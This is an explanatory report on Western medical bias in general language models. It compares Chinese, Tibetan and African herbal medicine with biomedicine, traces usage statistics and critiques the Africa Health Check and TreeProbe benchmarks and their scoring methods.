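# Western medical bias in general language models, and what training on other medical traditions changes

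## Medical systems, language models and three kinds of error

Western medical bias in a language model is a tendency to answer from biomedicine, the medicine taught in modern medical schools, when the question concerns another medical system, or to favour biomedical treatments over others. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on general models, which their developers trained for general use rather than for medicine. Someone who asks one about a Tibetan pulse reading or a West African bark infusion may get a wrong answer, an answer in the wrong vocabulary, or advice to take a biomedical drug instead. In the past few years, researchers have built tests for these failures and tried to correct them, mostly by training models further on texts missing from their original training or by supplying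 those texts with the question.

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines traditional medicine as systems of care that are "distinct from and pre-date biomedicine", as quoted in *Use of traditional medicine for hypertension, diabetes and hypercholesterolaemia* (Sulola, Sibai and colleagues, 2025). WHO's *Draft global traditional medicine strategy (2025–2034)* (2024) divides these systems into codified and non-codified ones. Chinese, Tibetan and Ayurvedic medicine (the last from India) have classical treatises and a written theory of the body, whereas much African herbal knowledge passes by word of mouth from healer to apprentice. The difference matters here because a developer can only train a model on what somebody has written down.

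### One patient, two diagnoses

Take an invented patient, a woman of forty who has felt tired for months, bloats after meals and has loose stools.

A biomedical doctor asks a patient about weight loss, blood in the stool, recent travel and family illness, and examines her abdomen. The doctor then orders a blood count to check for anaemia, and tests for coeliac antibodies, thyroid hormones and a marker of gut inflammation. Each result makes a particular disease more or less likely. If the antibodies are high and a biopsy shows damage to the small intestine, she has coeliac disease and must stop eating gluten. If the tests find nothing and she has recurring pain linked to her bowel movements, the likely diagnosis is irritable bowel syndrome.

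A Chinese medicine doctor hears the same complaints but collects different signs. He asks about her appetite and whether cold food makes things worse, looks at her tongue and feels the pulse at both wrists. If her tongue is pale and swollen with tooth marks along the edges, and her pulse is weak, these signs combine with the tiredness and loose stools to form a pattern called "spleen qi deficiency". Qi is roughly the vital activity that drives the body's functions. Grouping signs into a pattern is called syndrome differentiation, and the pattern determines the treatment, which here might be Four Gentlemen Decoction, a formula of ginseng, white atractylodes, poria and liquorice root. If her tongue had been red with a greasy yellow coating, he would have diagnosed damp-heat and prescribed something else.

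In Chinese medicine, the spleen in that diagnosis is a group of functions: turning food into qi and blood, moving fluids, and keeping blood inside the vessels. The anatomical spleen, under the left ribs, filters blood and plays no part in digestion, so a patient whose spleen has been surgically removed can still have spleen deficiency. A plain translation does not help much. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Metaphor to Mechanism*, warn that equating spleen qi deficiency with "digestive malfunction" oversimplifies the spleen's role in the theory.

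The two diagnoses are compatible. One coeliac patient may show spleen qi deficiency and another damp-heat, so diagnoses in one system cannot be translated one-for-one into the other. If the woman has coeliac disease and receives only the herbs, she will keep eating gluten. This is one reason people dispute whether a model's biomedical default is a fault.

### How many people use traditional medicine

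Ninety per cent of WHO Member States report that 40 to 90 per cent of their people use traditional, complementary or integrative medicine, according to the WHO Global Traditional Medicine Centre's *December 2027 News and Events* (2026), which is the centre's newsletter for December 2026 despite its title. UN News' *Traditional medicine use is now a global reality* (2025) gave much the same figure a year earlier. The figures come from governments, and "use" can mean almost anything from a weekly acupuncture session to a herbal tea.

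Population surveys vary widely too. Houghton, Nababan and Bascolo (2025), in *Data on the use of traditional and complementary medicine*, cite estimates of use over twelve months ranging from 24% in Switzerland to 71% in the Republic of Korea. They also found that the wording of questions in household surveys in the Americas differs too much for direct comparison.

Narrower questions give much smaller numbers. Oyebode, Kandala and colleagues (2016), in *Use of traditional medicine in middle-income countries*, analysed a WHO survey of 35,334 adults from 2007 to 2010, in which interviewers asked people which health care providers they had visited. In India, 19.0% had seen a traditional practitioner in the past year, compared with 9.4% in China and under 2% in both Ghana and South Africa. These figures don't include people who only brewed herbs at home. *Out of date statistics and traditional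 healers*, the researchers' own summary in Atlas of Science, adds that some people may have hidden their visits to appear modern.

Sulola and colleagues asked about remedies instead of practitioners, pooling 71 national surveys from low- and middle-income countries to study people with a diagnosis. Of those with diabetes, 14.7% were taking a traditional remedy for it, compared with 12.4% for high cholesterol and 8.1% for high blood pressure. Most of those taking remedies for diabetes or cholesterol also took biomedical drugs. A person who asks a chatbot about a herb for diabetes may well have a prescription too, so an answer that draws on only one medical system could miss an interaction between the herb and the drug.

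The claim that 80% of Africans rely on traditional medicine for their basic health care circulates far more widely than any of these figures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) repeats it from an earlier study of African herbal remedies. Africa Check's *Do 80% of South Africans regularly consult traditional healers?* traced it from a 2008 WHO fact sheet to a WHO strategy for 2002–2005, then to a strategy for the African region, and finally to WHO's *Traditional Medicine and Health Care Coverage* (1983). In that book Robert Bannerman, who once managed WHO's traditional medicine programme, wrote that healers, herbalists and midwives serve disadvantaged groups who total about 80% of the world's population and have no easy access to permanent health care.

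The original 80% referred to poor people around the world who had no clinics. It was not specific to Africans and did not measure visits to healers, and Bannerman gave no data or reference for it. Later writers changed what it was a percentage of. African Health Monitor (2003), a WHO periodical, applied it to Africans "from the cradle to the grave", and Peoples Gazette's *Over 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine* (2022) reported that WHO's regional director for Africa had repeated it that year. Health Policy Watch's *WHO's big push to integrate traditional medicine into global healthcare framework* gives the figure as more than 80% of the world's population, in over 170 of 194 Member States. 170 of 194 is 88%, so somebody may have turned a share of countries into a share of people.

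The claim has no known evidence behind it as a figure for the continent. It is false for South Africa, where 0.5% of households in a 2014 survey cited by Africa Check said they normally consulted a traditional healer. Traditional medicine is widely used in Ethiopia, however. *Prevalence of herbal and traditional medicine in Ethiopia*, a pooled analysis of twenty years of studies, puts use there at 65%, with a confidence interval from 52% to 77%.

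### How a general model learns medicine

Developers build a general model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of words and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next word more probable. The model learns medical facts without being taught medicine as a separate subject, because it needs them to predict text reliably, for example to finish a sentence about the first drug for type 2 diabetes. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with the answers they want. They usually add reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if human raters or an automatic check score them highly. Most of the facts come from pretraining, while the later training has more influence on tone, caution, and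 plausibly which treatment the model recommends.

Models learn more about a subject when people write about it often. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) showed this for hospital abbreviations in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They estimated how many documents in several open training corpora used an abbreviation in its clinical sense, then asked models to expand it. On one of their two test sets, frequency and accuracy had a rank correlation between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the model. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in a collection of American discharge notes but in only about a dozen documents of Dolma, an open corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the models they tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded it correctly. Larger models did better on rare terms.

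The same team checked twelve disputed health claims. Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis and 61% supported a link between fluoride and cancer, and none of the three models with known training data denied either claim. Twelve claims is a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that frequency caused the models' answers. Jia and colleagues also did not study traditional medicine. Still, if an abbreviation that American doctors write every day can be too rare for a model to learn, a model is unlikely to learn a Tibetan term for a humour.

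Developers seldom publish enough to show how rare such text is in their training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) notes that OpenAI gives no detailed breakdown of its sources, and that Meta describes its data as "a new mix" of public internet text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, treats the mix of languages and the mix of subjects as separate items to check. Without these disclosures, outsiders have to estimate. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had models generate 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and identified the language of every passage, on the assumption that a model's random output resembles its training data. For Llama 2, one of the few models with a published language mix, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80).

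| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | All languages outside the ten most common on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a general copy of the web) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 1.0 |

The last column combines Tibetan, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Swahili with every other smaller language. Takase and Honda used small versions of these models, and newer models may differ. Language is also only a rough guide to medical tradition, since a Chinese hospital's website may describe only biomedicine and many English books explain Ayurveda.

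*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports that a filter for medical text kept less than 10% of each of three large web corpora. Some developers add research papers on purpose. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the PubMed databases, which index and store biomedical research, make up about 17% of one open corpus. These counts don't divide medical text by tradition, so the share that belongs to any one tradition is unknown, though probably tiny.

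### Where a tradition's texts can enter

Developers can add the missing texts in several ways. Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-word prediction, using a large new body of text such as the classics and textbooks of Chinese medicine. Biomedicine was an early use of this method. *Facts Fade Fast* reports that PMC-Llama and BioMistral are general models trained further on PubMed.

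The benefit of further training depends on how much the model already knew and how much new text there is. On Jia and colleagues' abbreviation test, Meditron 70B, a medical model built on Llama 2, scored 81%, compared with 73% for its base model. OpenBioLLM 70B, built on the stronger Llama 3, scored 80%, compared with 83% for its base. Takase and Honda studied Japanese culture, which is perhaps a closer parallel to a medical tradition. After further training on about 210 billion Japanese tokens, a Llama model's score on a Japanese quiz rose from 27.5 to 65.5. But across models, the gains grew only with the logarithm of the computing used on Japanese text, so each equal gain took several times more computing than the last. Starting from an existing model took no less computing for this purpose than starting from scratch. Another model gained 20 points on the quiz, but its score on Japanese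 school mathematics fell from 76.0 to 32.8. Tibetan medicine probably has far fewer than 210 billion tokens of writing.

Supervised fine-tuning needs far less material. The developer trains the model on questions paired with the desired answers, such as patient descriptions with the correct pattern and formula. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, such as a panel of practitioners or an answer key. A general model given any of these kinds of further training on one field's material is called a domain-tuned model.

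Retrieval keeps the model unchanged and uses a search program to find relevant passages in a store of texts. The program adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, so that the model can base its answer on them. The option that takes the least work is to change only the wording of the prompt, by adding an instruction to answer within Chinese medicine or by including worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with no examples zero-shot, a prompt with one example one-shot, and a prompt with several few-shot.

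### Three kinds of error

The choice among these remedies depends on what went wrong. For example, someone might describe the tired patient's tongue and pulse to a model and ask for the Chinese medicine pattern and a formula.

The model might reply that she has "liver fire flaring up" and needs a formula to drain it. This is a knowledge gap, because the answer belongs to Chinese medicine but is wrong by its rules. Or the model might reply that she has irritable bowel syndrome and should cut down on onions and beans. This is drift, which means answering a question about one medical system with the concepts or treatments of another. Drift can also be towards systems other than biomedicine. A model that answered a question about Tibetan medicine with "spleen qi deficiency" would have drifted to Chinese medicine.

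Treatment preference shows only when a model can choose between treatments from two medical systems. Suppose a question asks whether the patient should take Four Gentlemen Decoction or loperamide, a common drug for diarrhoea. If the model consistently gives answers like "Loperamide, because trials support it", it has a treatment preference. The answer may still be good advice, so calling the preference an error requires a further argument about what the person asking needed.

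A low test score could result from any of these. Two models could each answer 60 out of 100 multiple-choice questions on Chinese medicine correctly, but one might choose a wrong Chinese pattern in all 40 of its misses and the other a biomedical disease. The obvious thing to try for the first model is more training on Chinese medicine texts, while an instruction to stay within Chinese medicine might be enough for the second.

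To tell these kinds of error apart, a test needs wrong options (distractors) of known origin. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote such distractors for *TreeProbe*, a test of Tibetan medicine. Each question has one distractor from within Tibetan medicine, one from Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. They interpret choosing the Tibetan distractor as a gap in knowledge and choosing either of the others as cultural bias.

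That reading goes a little too far. A student who had never opened a Tibetan medical book would also pick the biomedical option, because it was the only one she recognised, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall back on outside systems when they lack Tibetan knowledge. The source of a wrong answer therefore doesn't show why the model chose it. Researchers could learn more by repeating the question without the options from outside systems. If the model then answers correctly more often than guessing would explain, it had at least some of the knowledge but still chose the outside answer. The TreeProbe questions are also in Tibetan, so a model that reads Tibetan badly will lose points however much it knows about the humours.

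A test of treatment preference has to offer two reasonable treatments, such as an herb and a drug, unlike an exam question, which has one right answer. If the test's makers count the herb as correct and the drug as wrong, the "accuracy" score measures how often the model's choice of treatment matches theirs.

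## African herbal remedies: does a model prefer the Western drug?

Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Africa Health Check*, tested whether models prefer a standard drug to an African herbal remedy that is, by their account, about as safe and effective. When they compared the probabilities the models assigned to a herb and a drug, the models clearly favoured the drug. But when they listed two herbs and two drugs without mentioning a patient or illness, most models showed no such preference, and one picked a herb nearly four times out of five.

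### The remedies and the models

The remedies come from English-language papers in PubMed, published from 2020 to 2024. The dataset has over 130 country-remedy pairs, covering ten countries and more than 100 remedies. Each entry gives the plant's botanical name, the parts people use and the condition they treat with it. In Uganda, for example, people use the leaves and roots of bitter leaf (*Vernonia amygdalina*) for fever and malaria. People in Ghana use hoary basil for respiratory problems, and people in Morocco use dwarf palm for digestive problems.

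Nimo and colleagues kept a remedy only if peer-reviewed research had documented outcomes and safety comparable to those of an established drug for the same condition. This rule was meant to make the herb and the drug equally reasonable choices.

Their screening checklist is looser than that rule. A study had to describe the plant part, preparation and dose, and meet an undefined "minimum evidence threshold". Safety data and a control group were optional. It is hard to see how a study could show that a herb matches a drug without comparing the two, and Nimo and colleagues concede that their assumption of equivalence may not always hold. The choice of drugs also raises doubts. In the one full example they print, the drug for malaria in Cameroon is chloroquine, to which malaria parasites in most of Africa have been resistant for decades.

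All five were open models from 2024 that their developers had tuned on biomedicine: BioMistral-7B, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of OpenBioLLM and UltraMedical. The pairwise test of herb against drug included only the three smaller models.

### The Cultural Bias Score

In the pairwise test, each prompt describes a patient and leaves a blank for the treatment. The researchers fill the blank with the herb, then with the drug, and measure the probability the model assigns to each, rather than having it write an answer.

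A model splits a name into tokens and gives each token a probability. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. Nimo and colleagues average these logarithms over the tokens of a name, which gives one score for the herb and one for the drug. The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) is the share of prompts on which the drug scores at least as high as the herb:

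$$\text{CBS} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,a,b)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\log \hat{P}(b\mid x) \ge \log \hat{P}(a\mid x)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of prompts and |*D*| their number, *x* is a prompt, *a* the herb and *b* the drug. The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Five invented prompts show how it works:

| Invented prompt | Herb's score | Drug's score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
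| Malaria, Uganda | bitter leaf, −3.1 | artesunate, −2.2 | 1 |
| Wound, Zambia | aloe vera, −1.4 | povidone-iodine, −1.9 | 0 |
| Cough, Ghana | hoary basil, −3.8 | dextromethorphan, −2.0 | 1 |
| Indigestion, Morocco | dwarf palm, −4.4 | omeprazole, −1.5 | 1 |
| Skin infection, Eritrea | penwiper plant, −2.7 | mupirocin, −2.6 | 1 |

The drug wins four times out of five, so the CBS is 4/5 = 0.8. The narrow win in Eritrea counts as much as the wide one in Morocco. A model with no preference would score about 0.5.

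The score comes from *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which used it to study Arabic. One of the paper's prompts is a social media post about Arab home cooking with the name of the dish left out. The paper checked whether a model gave a Western dish a higher probability than an Arab one. Only an Arab dish fits, so a good model should score near 0%. The models it tested mostly scored between 40% and 60%.

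The score is harder to interpret for medicine. A herb and an equally good drug both fit the blank, so no particular value is obviously correct. Nimo and colleagues treat a score near 0.6 as fairly balanced and anything above 0.7 as a strong leaning towards drugs, but they don't justify these cut-offs. They also compare only one herb with one drug in each prompt. Naous and colleagues compared 50 Arab names with 50 Western ones, which gave 2,500 comparisons per prompt, so one odd name had little effect on the score.

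### How examples and roles changed the score

With no examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B scored about 0.73, and OpenBioLLM-8B and UltraMedical-8B scored about 0.80. Nimo and colleagues don't give the number of prompts. If there were about 130, one for each pair in the dataset, the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 would run from roughly 0.65 to 0.81. That would put all three scores well above 0.5, though the difference between the models may be due to chance.

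Adding a few worked examples lowered the score for all three models, by 0.05 to 0.20 for most of them. Giving the model a role had mixed effects. (Nimo and colleagues call this "instruction tuning", but it changes the prompt and involves no training.) BioMistral-7B fell to about 0.63 and OpenBioLLM-8B to a moderate score, while UltraMedical-8B's score rose until it favoured drugs very strongly.

The paper includes its multiple-choice prompts but not the prompts for this task, so it's hard to say why UltraMedical-8B's results changed as they did. Perhaps the role was something like "experienced physician", which could plausibly make a drug more likely. Naous and colleagues also found that examples worked better than labels. Placing Arab names before the prompt lowered the score for most models, while a tag marking the prompt as Arab had little effect.

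However, examples may lower the CBS simply because the model copies their pattern. If every example ends with the name of a plant, the model can put a plant in the blank too. The lower score would not show what the model would recommend to a patient who just described her symptoms.

### Cultural Bias Attribution

A high CBS could come from what the model learned in training or from something in the prompt. To separate these, Nimo and colleagues introduced Cultural Bias Attribution (CBA). It relies on integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that divides a model's output score among the parts of its input. For one prompt and one treatment, it works like this:

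1. Write a baseline version of the prompt. Here that is the same prompt without its cultural information, such as the country.
2. The model represents every token as a list of numbers. Move those numbers from their baseline values to their values in the full prompt in small, equal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually suffice.
3. At each step, compute the gradient, which is how fast the treatment's log-probability changes as each number changes.
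4. Average the gradients for each number and multiply by the distance that the number moved. Adding up the results for a token gives that token's contribution.

Nimo and colleagues then add up the contributions of all the tokens in the prompt, once for the drug and once for the herb. CBA is the share of prompts on which the drug's total is at least as large as the herb's.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the contributions add up to the score for the full prompt minus the score for the baseline. The total for a drug is therefore the amount by which the cultural details raised its log-probability. In the invented malaria prompt, suppose that mentioning Uganda raises bitter leaf from −4.0 to −3.1 and artesunate from −2.5 to −2.2. The herb gained 0.9 and the drug only 0.3, so the prompt counts as 0 for CBA. It still counts as 1 for CBS, because the drug remains more probable. This calculation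 needs only four probabilities and no gradients. Gradients can show which words mattered, but the published results contain only totals.

So a high CBA means that the cultural details usually shift the model's preference towards the drug. Nimo and colleagues define it this way, but when they discuss their results, they treat a high CBA combined with a moderate CBS as a sign that a well-designed prompt is steering the model towards local remedies. The definition doesn't support this reading. When they added examples, CBS fell and CBA rose for BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B. By the definition, these models favoured the drug less often overall, but the cultural details shifted them towards it on more prompts. Something other than the cultural details, perhaps the format of the examples, probably lowered the CBS.

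By contrast, both of UltraMedical-8B's scores fell when it was given examples. Nimo and colleagues describe this as reduced responsiveness to the prompt, but by their own formula it looks like the best result of the three, because the model favoured drugs less and the cultural details helped herbs more often.

### Choosing among four options

All five models took the multiple-choice test. Each question offers two herbs and two drugs, and only one herb counts as correct. For a man with malaria in Cameroon, the options are *Spilanthes oleracea* (the correct herb), dwarf palm (the wrong herb), chloroquine (a malaria drug) and metformin (a diabetes drug). In the no-context version, the prompt contains only these four names and an instruction to choose the most appropriate answer. The full-context version adds a description of the patient and a question.

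| Share of answers (%) | No context: either herb | No context: either drug | Full context: right herb | Full context: wrong herb | Full context: either drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 52.2 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 53.8 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 37.1 | 15.0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 78.5 | 21.5 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 13.9 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 55.9 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 37.1 | 15.0 |
| UltraMedical-70B | 48.9 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.9 |

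Without context, four of the models split their answers fairly evenly between herbs and drugs, and OpenBioLLM-70B strongly favoured herbs. This seems to contradict the pairwise test, where all three small models leaned towards drugs.

The even splits are weak evidence of balance, though. Each question lists four treatments without describing a patient or an illness, so it has no right answer, and a model that picked at random would also choose herbs half the time. BioMistral-7B chose each kind of option between 22.8% and 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random picking.

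The two tests also measure different things. In the multiple-choice test, all four names are in the prompt and the model only has to produce a letter, so the rarity of a plant's name matters little. In the pairwise test, the model has to assign a high probability to the name itself. The same model could easily show no preference on the first test and favour drugs on the second, with no change in how it rates herbs. OpenBioLLM-70B, the model that leaned towards herbs, was not given the pairwise test.

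Without context, UltraMedical-70B chose the drug that suited the patient left out of the prompt 44.2% of the time and the unsuitable drug 6.9% of the time, although nothing in the prompt named the illness. The herbs in the list may have hinted at the illness, or the suitable drugs may just have been better known. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose popular wrong answers, whether researchers score the answer's letter or its full text. Familiarity could also explain part of the preference for drugs in the pairwise test.

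### A herb, but not the right herb

With the full context, every model gave the correct herb more often. UltraMedical-70B improved most, from 24.6% to 52.4%. Nimo and colleagues take these gains as a sign that cultural and medical details help models find the right remedy.

But the added question was "What commonly used traditional medicinal herbal plant is most appropriate for their treatment?", which explicitly calls for a herb. A model that answers "chloroquine" has therefore drifted from the question rather than shown a treatment preference. Switching from drugs to herbs shows that a model can respond to the word "herbal", but it may still have no information about African medicine.

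The models mostly couldn't tell the right herb from the wrong one, which this report classes as a knowledge gap. When BioMistral-7B chose a herb, it picked the correct one 50.6% of the time without context and 50.4% when given the patient, country and illness, no better than chance. UltraMedical-70B did best, at 58%. If it had stayed at its earlier 50%, the switch from drugs to herbs alone would still have produced about three-quarters of its improvement. Nimo and colleagues write that models "may lock onto any herbal answer" once the question is about traditional medicine.

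Nimo and colleagues also ran a version of the test with false cultural notes beside every option. The notes described *Spilanthes oleracea* as widely used in rural Southeast Asia and chloroquine as used for centuries in European folk medicine. Accuracy rose in all five models, by 10.3 points in OpenBioLLM-70B, when it should have held steady or dropped slightly. Nimo and colleagues conclude that superficial cues had swayed OpenBioLLM-70B.

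The prompt's wording may be a more ordinary explanation. It includes a warning that the notes may be misleading and an instruction to choose the "aligned traditional remedy", which is a second request for a herb. With this prompt, OpenBioLLM-70B's drug answers fell from 13.9% to 2.2%. That drop would account for about two-thirds of its gain, even if the model had become no better at telling the herbs apart.

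### Is a rare name a rejected treatment?

The pairwise result is the main evidence for a preference, but a herb might score low only because its name is unusual, not because the model disfavours the treatment.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens. A model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water may assign "whirlpool bath" a low probability because most of the probability goes to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't among the options. Plants with several names have the same problem. The dataset lists one Ghanaian herb as *Ocimum canum*, hoary basil, akokobesa and eme. Even if a model favored this herb, its probability would be split among the four names, while a drug usually has one dominant generic name.

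The correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt. Suppose a drug has a probability of 2% after a description of a Ghanaian patient's cough and 1% after the bare words "the treatment is", while hoary basil has 0.1% and 0.01%. CBS would count this prompt for the drug, because the drug is far more probable after the description. The corrected score would count it for the herb, because the description made the herb ten times more probable and only doubled the drug's probability. On one set of science questions, the correction raised GPT-3's accuracy from 43.8% with averaged log-probabilities to 58.0%, but on an easier set accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.3%.

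Averaging over tokens, as Nimo and colleagues do, causes a different distortion. Suppose a model splits a plant's name into four tokens with log-probabilities of −6.0, −2.0, −0.5 and −0.3. The first token is hard to predict, but the rest are easier once it is known. The total is −8.8 and the average is −2.2. A drug with two tokens at −3.0 and −1.6 has a total of −4.6 and an average of −2.3, so the drug scores higher on the total but the herb scores higher on the average. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that totals generally favour short answers, and that averaging replaces this bias with one that depends on how the model splits words. Averaging may therefore have helped some of the herbs, and the direction of the overall error is unknown.

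The language of the prompt also matters. When Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, translated the Arabic prompts and names into English, the models' preference for Western names fell in nearly all cases. The models also sometimes did badly at picking out names from a text when those names occurred fewer than ten times in a large web corpus. A plant that a few PubMed papers mention could easily be that rare.

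The low scores are still a problem, because a model that assigns a herb's name a low probability, for whatever reason, will seldom mention that herb to users. But to fix this, a developer needs to know whether the model disfavors the remedy or had little training data about it, and the CBS can't distinguish between the two.

### Errors in the results, and models left out

The published full-context results for OpenBioLLM-8B and UltraMedical-8B are identical, down to the decimal, for all four kinds of answer. Two different models are very unlikely to match this exactly, so one row is probably a copying mistake. The same two rows appear in the version of *Africa Health Check* that the team presented at EAAMO, a conference on fairness in algorithms.

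The text also disagrees with the table. According to the text, all models chose the unsuitable drug less than 1% of the time once they had context, but in the full-context version only BioMistral-7B did, and the others ranged from 2.7% to 6.6%. The text also reports that the wrong herb's share rose by 10 to 22 points, but for OpenBioLLM-70B it fell by about two. In the chart of CBS against CBA, the caption and the text swap the axes. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding about herbs, which holds for BioMistral-7B and both 70B models without the suspect rows, but they are a reason not to rely on any single number.

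The study's dataset records what researchers have published about plants, not what clinics or healers in these countries prescribe. Yet Bui and colleagues cite the study as showing that medical models default to Western treatments even where "local health systems would prescribe otherwise". *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) says the study covers a single cultural group, but if anything the study combines too many, because it treats each country as one culture. Nimo and colleagues point out that Yoruba and Hausa herbal practice differ within Nigeria alone.

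The biggest gap is the choice of models. Nimo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions but didn't test it or any other general model. Tuning on biomedical text could itself make a model favour drugs, and without results from the untuned versions, nobody can tell how much of the preference was there before. Medical models also aren't a good stand-in for general ones, since *AfriMed-QA* (Nimo et al., 2025) found that biomedical models did worse on African medical exam questions. A more direct test would be to describe the same patients to a current general model, ask what treatment it suggests without mentioning herbs, and count how often it names the local remedy, the drug or both.

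## Tibetan medicine: which medical system do the wrong answers come from?

General models' wrong answers about Tibetan medicine can lean towards Chinese medicine as well as biomedicine. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the multiple-choice questions in TreeProbe. The wrong answers leaned towards Chinese medicine in three models and biomedicine in two, with hardly any lean in the sixth. The researchers also conclude that the errors come mainly from drift into other medical systems rather than confusion within Tibetan medicine. Their main measure gives little support for that, because two of the three wrong options on every question come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that guessed at random would also appear to drift. Two follow-up tests give better evidence.

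### Wind, bile and phlegm

Tibetan doctors explain illness through three *nyes pa*: *rlung* (wind), *mkhris pa* (bile) and *bad kan* (phlegm). According to Deane's *rLung, Mind, and Mental Health* (2019), wind moves the breath and the limbs, bile drives digestion, hunger, thirst and body heat, and phlegm keeps body and mind steady, brings sleep and lubricates the joints. Every disease involves a disturbance in at least one of them, and diet, karma or spirits may also contribute.

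English writers usually call the three *nyes pa* of Tibetan medicine "humours", after the fluids of ancient Greek medicine. Deane warns that this is misleading. Greek doctors wanted the humours in balance, whereas *nyes pa* literally means "fault" or "weakness", and Tibetan medicine often treats all three as harmful by nature.

The central text of Tibetan medicine is the twelfth-century *Four Tantras*, which combines Tibetan ideas with material from Sanskrit and Chinese sources. A Tibetan doctor examines the tongue, urine and pulse to find out which humour is disturbed, then treats the patient with diet, changes in daily habits, medicines and external therapies.

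### One question, four kinds of answer

To build TreeProbe, eight Tibetan speakers with degrees in Tibetan medicine went through the *Four Tantras* and filled in a form for each disease. The form had 17 fields, such as cause, pulse, urine and diet, and they left a field empty if the text had nothing on it. Three licensed Tibetan physicians checked the forms against the source passages and kept 467 of 506 diseases. Each question gives some of the fields for a disease and asks for one or more of the others. The finished test has 4,719 questions, 3,289 multiple-choice and 1,430 open.

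An invented question shows how the four options work. It draws on *Tibetan Medicine for Diabetes Mellitus*, which describes a phlegm type of diabetes caused by overeating. "A heavy man who overeats is urinating a lot. What is the underlying disturbance?"

| Option | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Excess phlegm | Correct |
| Excess wind | Wrong within Tibetan medicine |
| Yin deficiency with dryness and heat | Chinese medicine |
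| Insulin resistance | Biomedicine |

Each question has three wrong answers, one each from Tibetan medicine, Chinese medicine and biomedicine. A Tibetan medicine expert wrote the Tibetan one by replacing the correct value with a closely related one, such as a different humour. To get the other two, an expert rewrote the question in Chinese as a plain clinical description, without Tibetan terms. Three doctors of Chinese medicine and three biomedical doctors read the description, without seeing the right answer, and gave the most likely answer in their own system. The annotators then translated these answers into Tibetan. Five experts sorted each question's options without seeing the labels, and a question stayed in the test only if at least four of them agreed.

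The weak point is the prompt, which tells the model to "Choose the most appropriate answer" without mentioning Tibetan medicine. The model has to infer the medical system from the language and from terms in the question, such as the humours. A question about medication may give little more than the patient's main complaint, and a model that picks the biomedical drug there hasn't clearly broken any instruction. Adding "according to Tibetan medicine" to the prompt would have shown how much of the drift towards biomedical answers comes from this ambiguity.

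### Fluent Tibetan, weak medicine

The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven kinds of multiple-choice question. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | One-shot (%) | Errors lean towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.6 | 64.3 | Neither |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.9 | 65.9 | Chinese medicine |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 | 65.5 | Biomedicine |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.1 | 57.5 | Chinese medicine |
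| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 42.5 | 44.0 | Chinese medicine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6 | 45.2 | Biomedicine |

Scores varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% on lifestyle advice but only 31.4% on naming the disease from the patient's signs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment questions are easier because models can carry over routines and vocabulary from the other two systems. If so, some of the correct answers are weak evidence that a model knows Tibetan medicine.

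DeepSeek scored 15.7% on the 491 diet questions, too far below the score expected from guessing to be chance. Something about the wrong options must have led the model to choose them. The published results don't break down these errors, so it isn't clear which medical system those options came from.

Adding one worked example to the prompt raised every model's average score, by 1.5 points (DeepSeek) to 7.4 points (GPT-5.4). More than half of GPT-5.4's gain came from questions on external therapies, where its score rose from 46.8% to 76.3%. Claude's score fell slightly on three of the seven kinds of question. An example can show a model what a right answer looks like, but it adds only one fact about Tibetan medicine.

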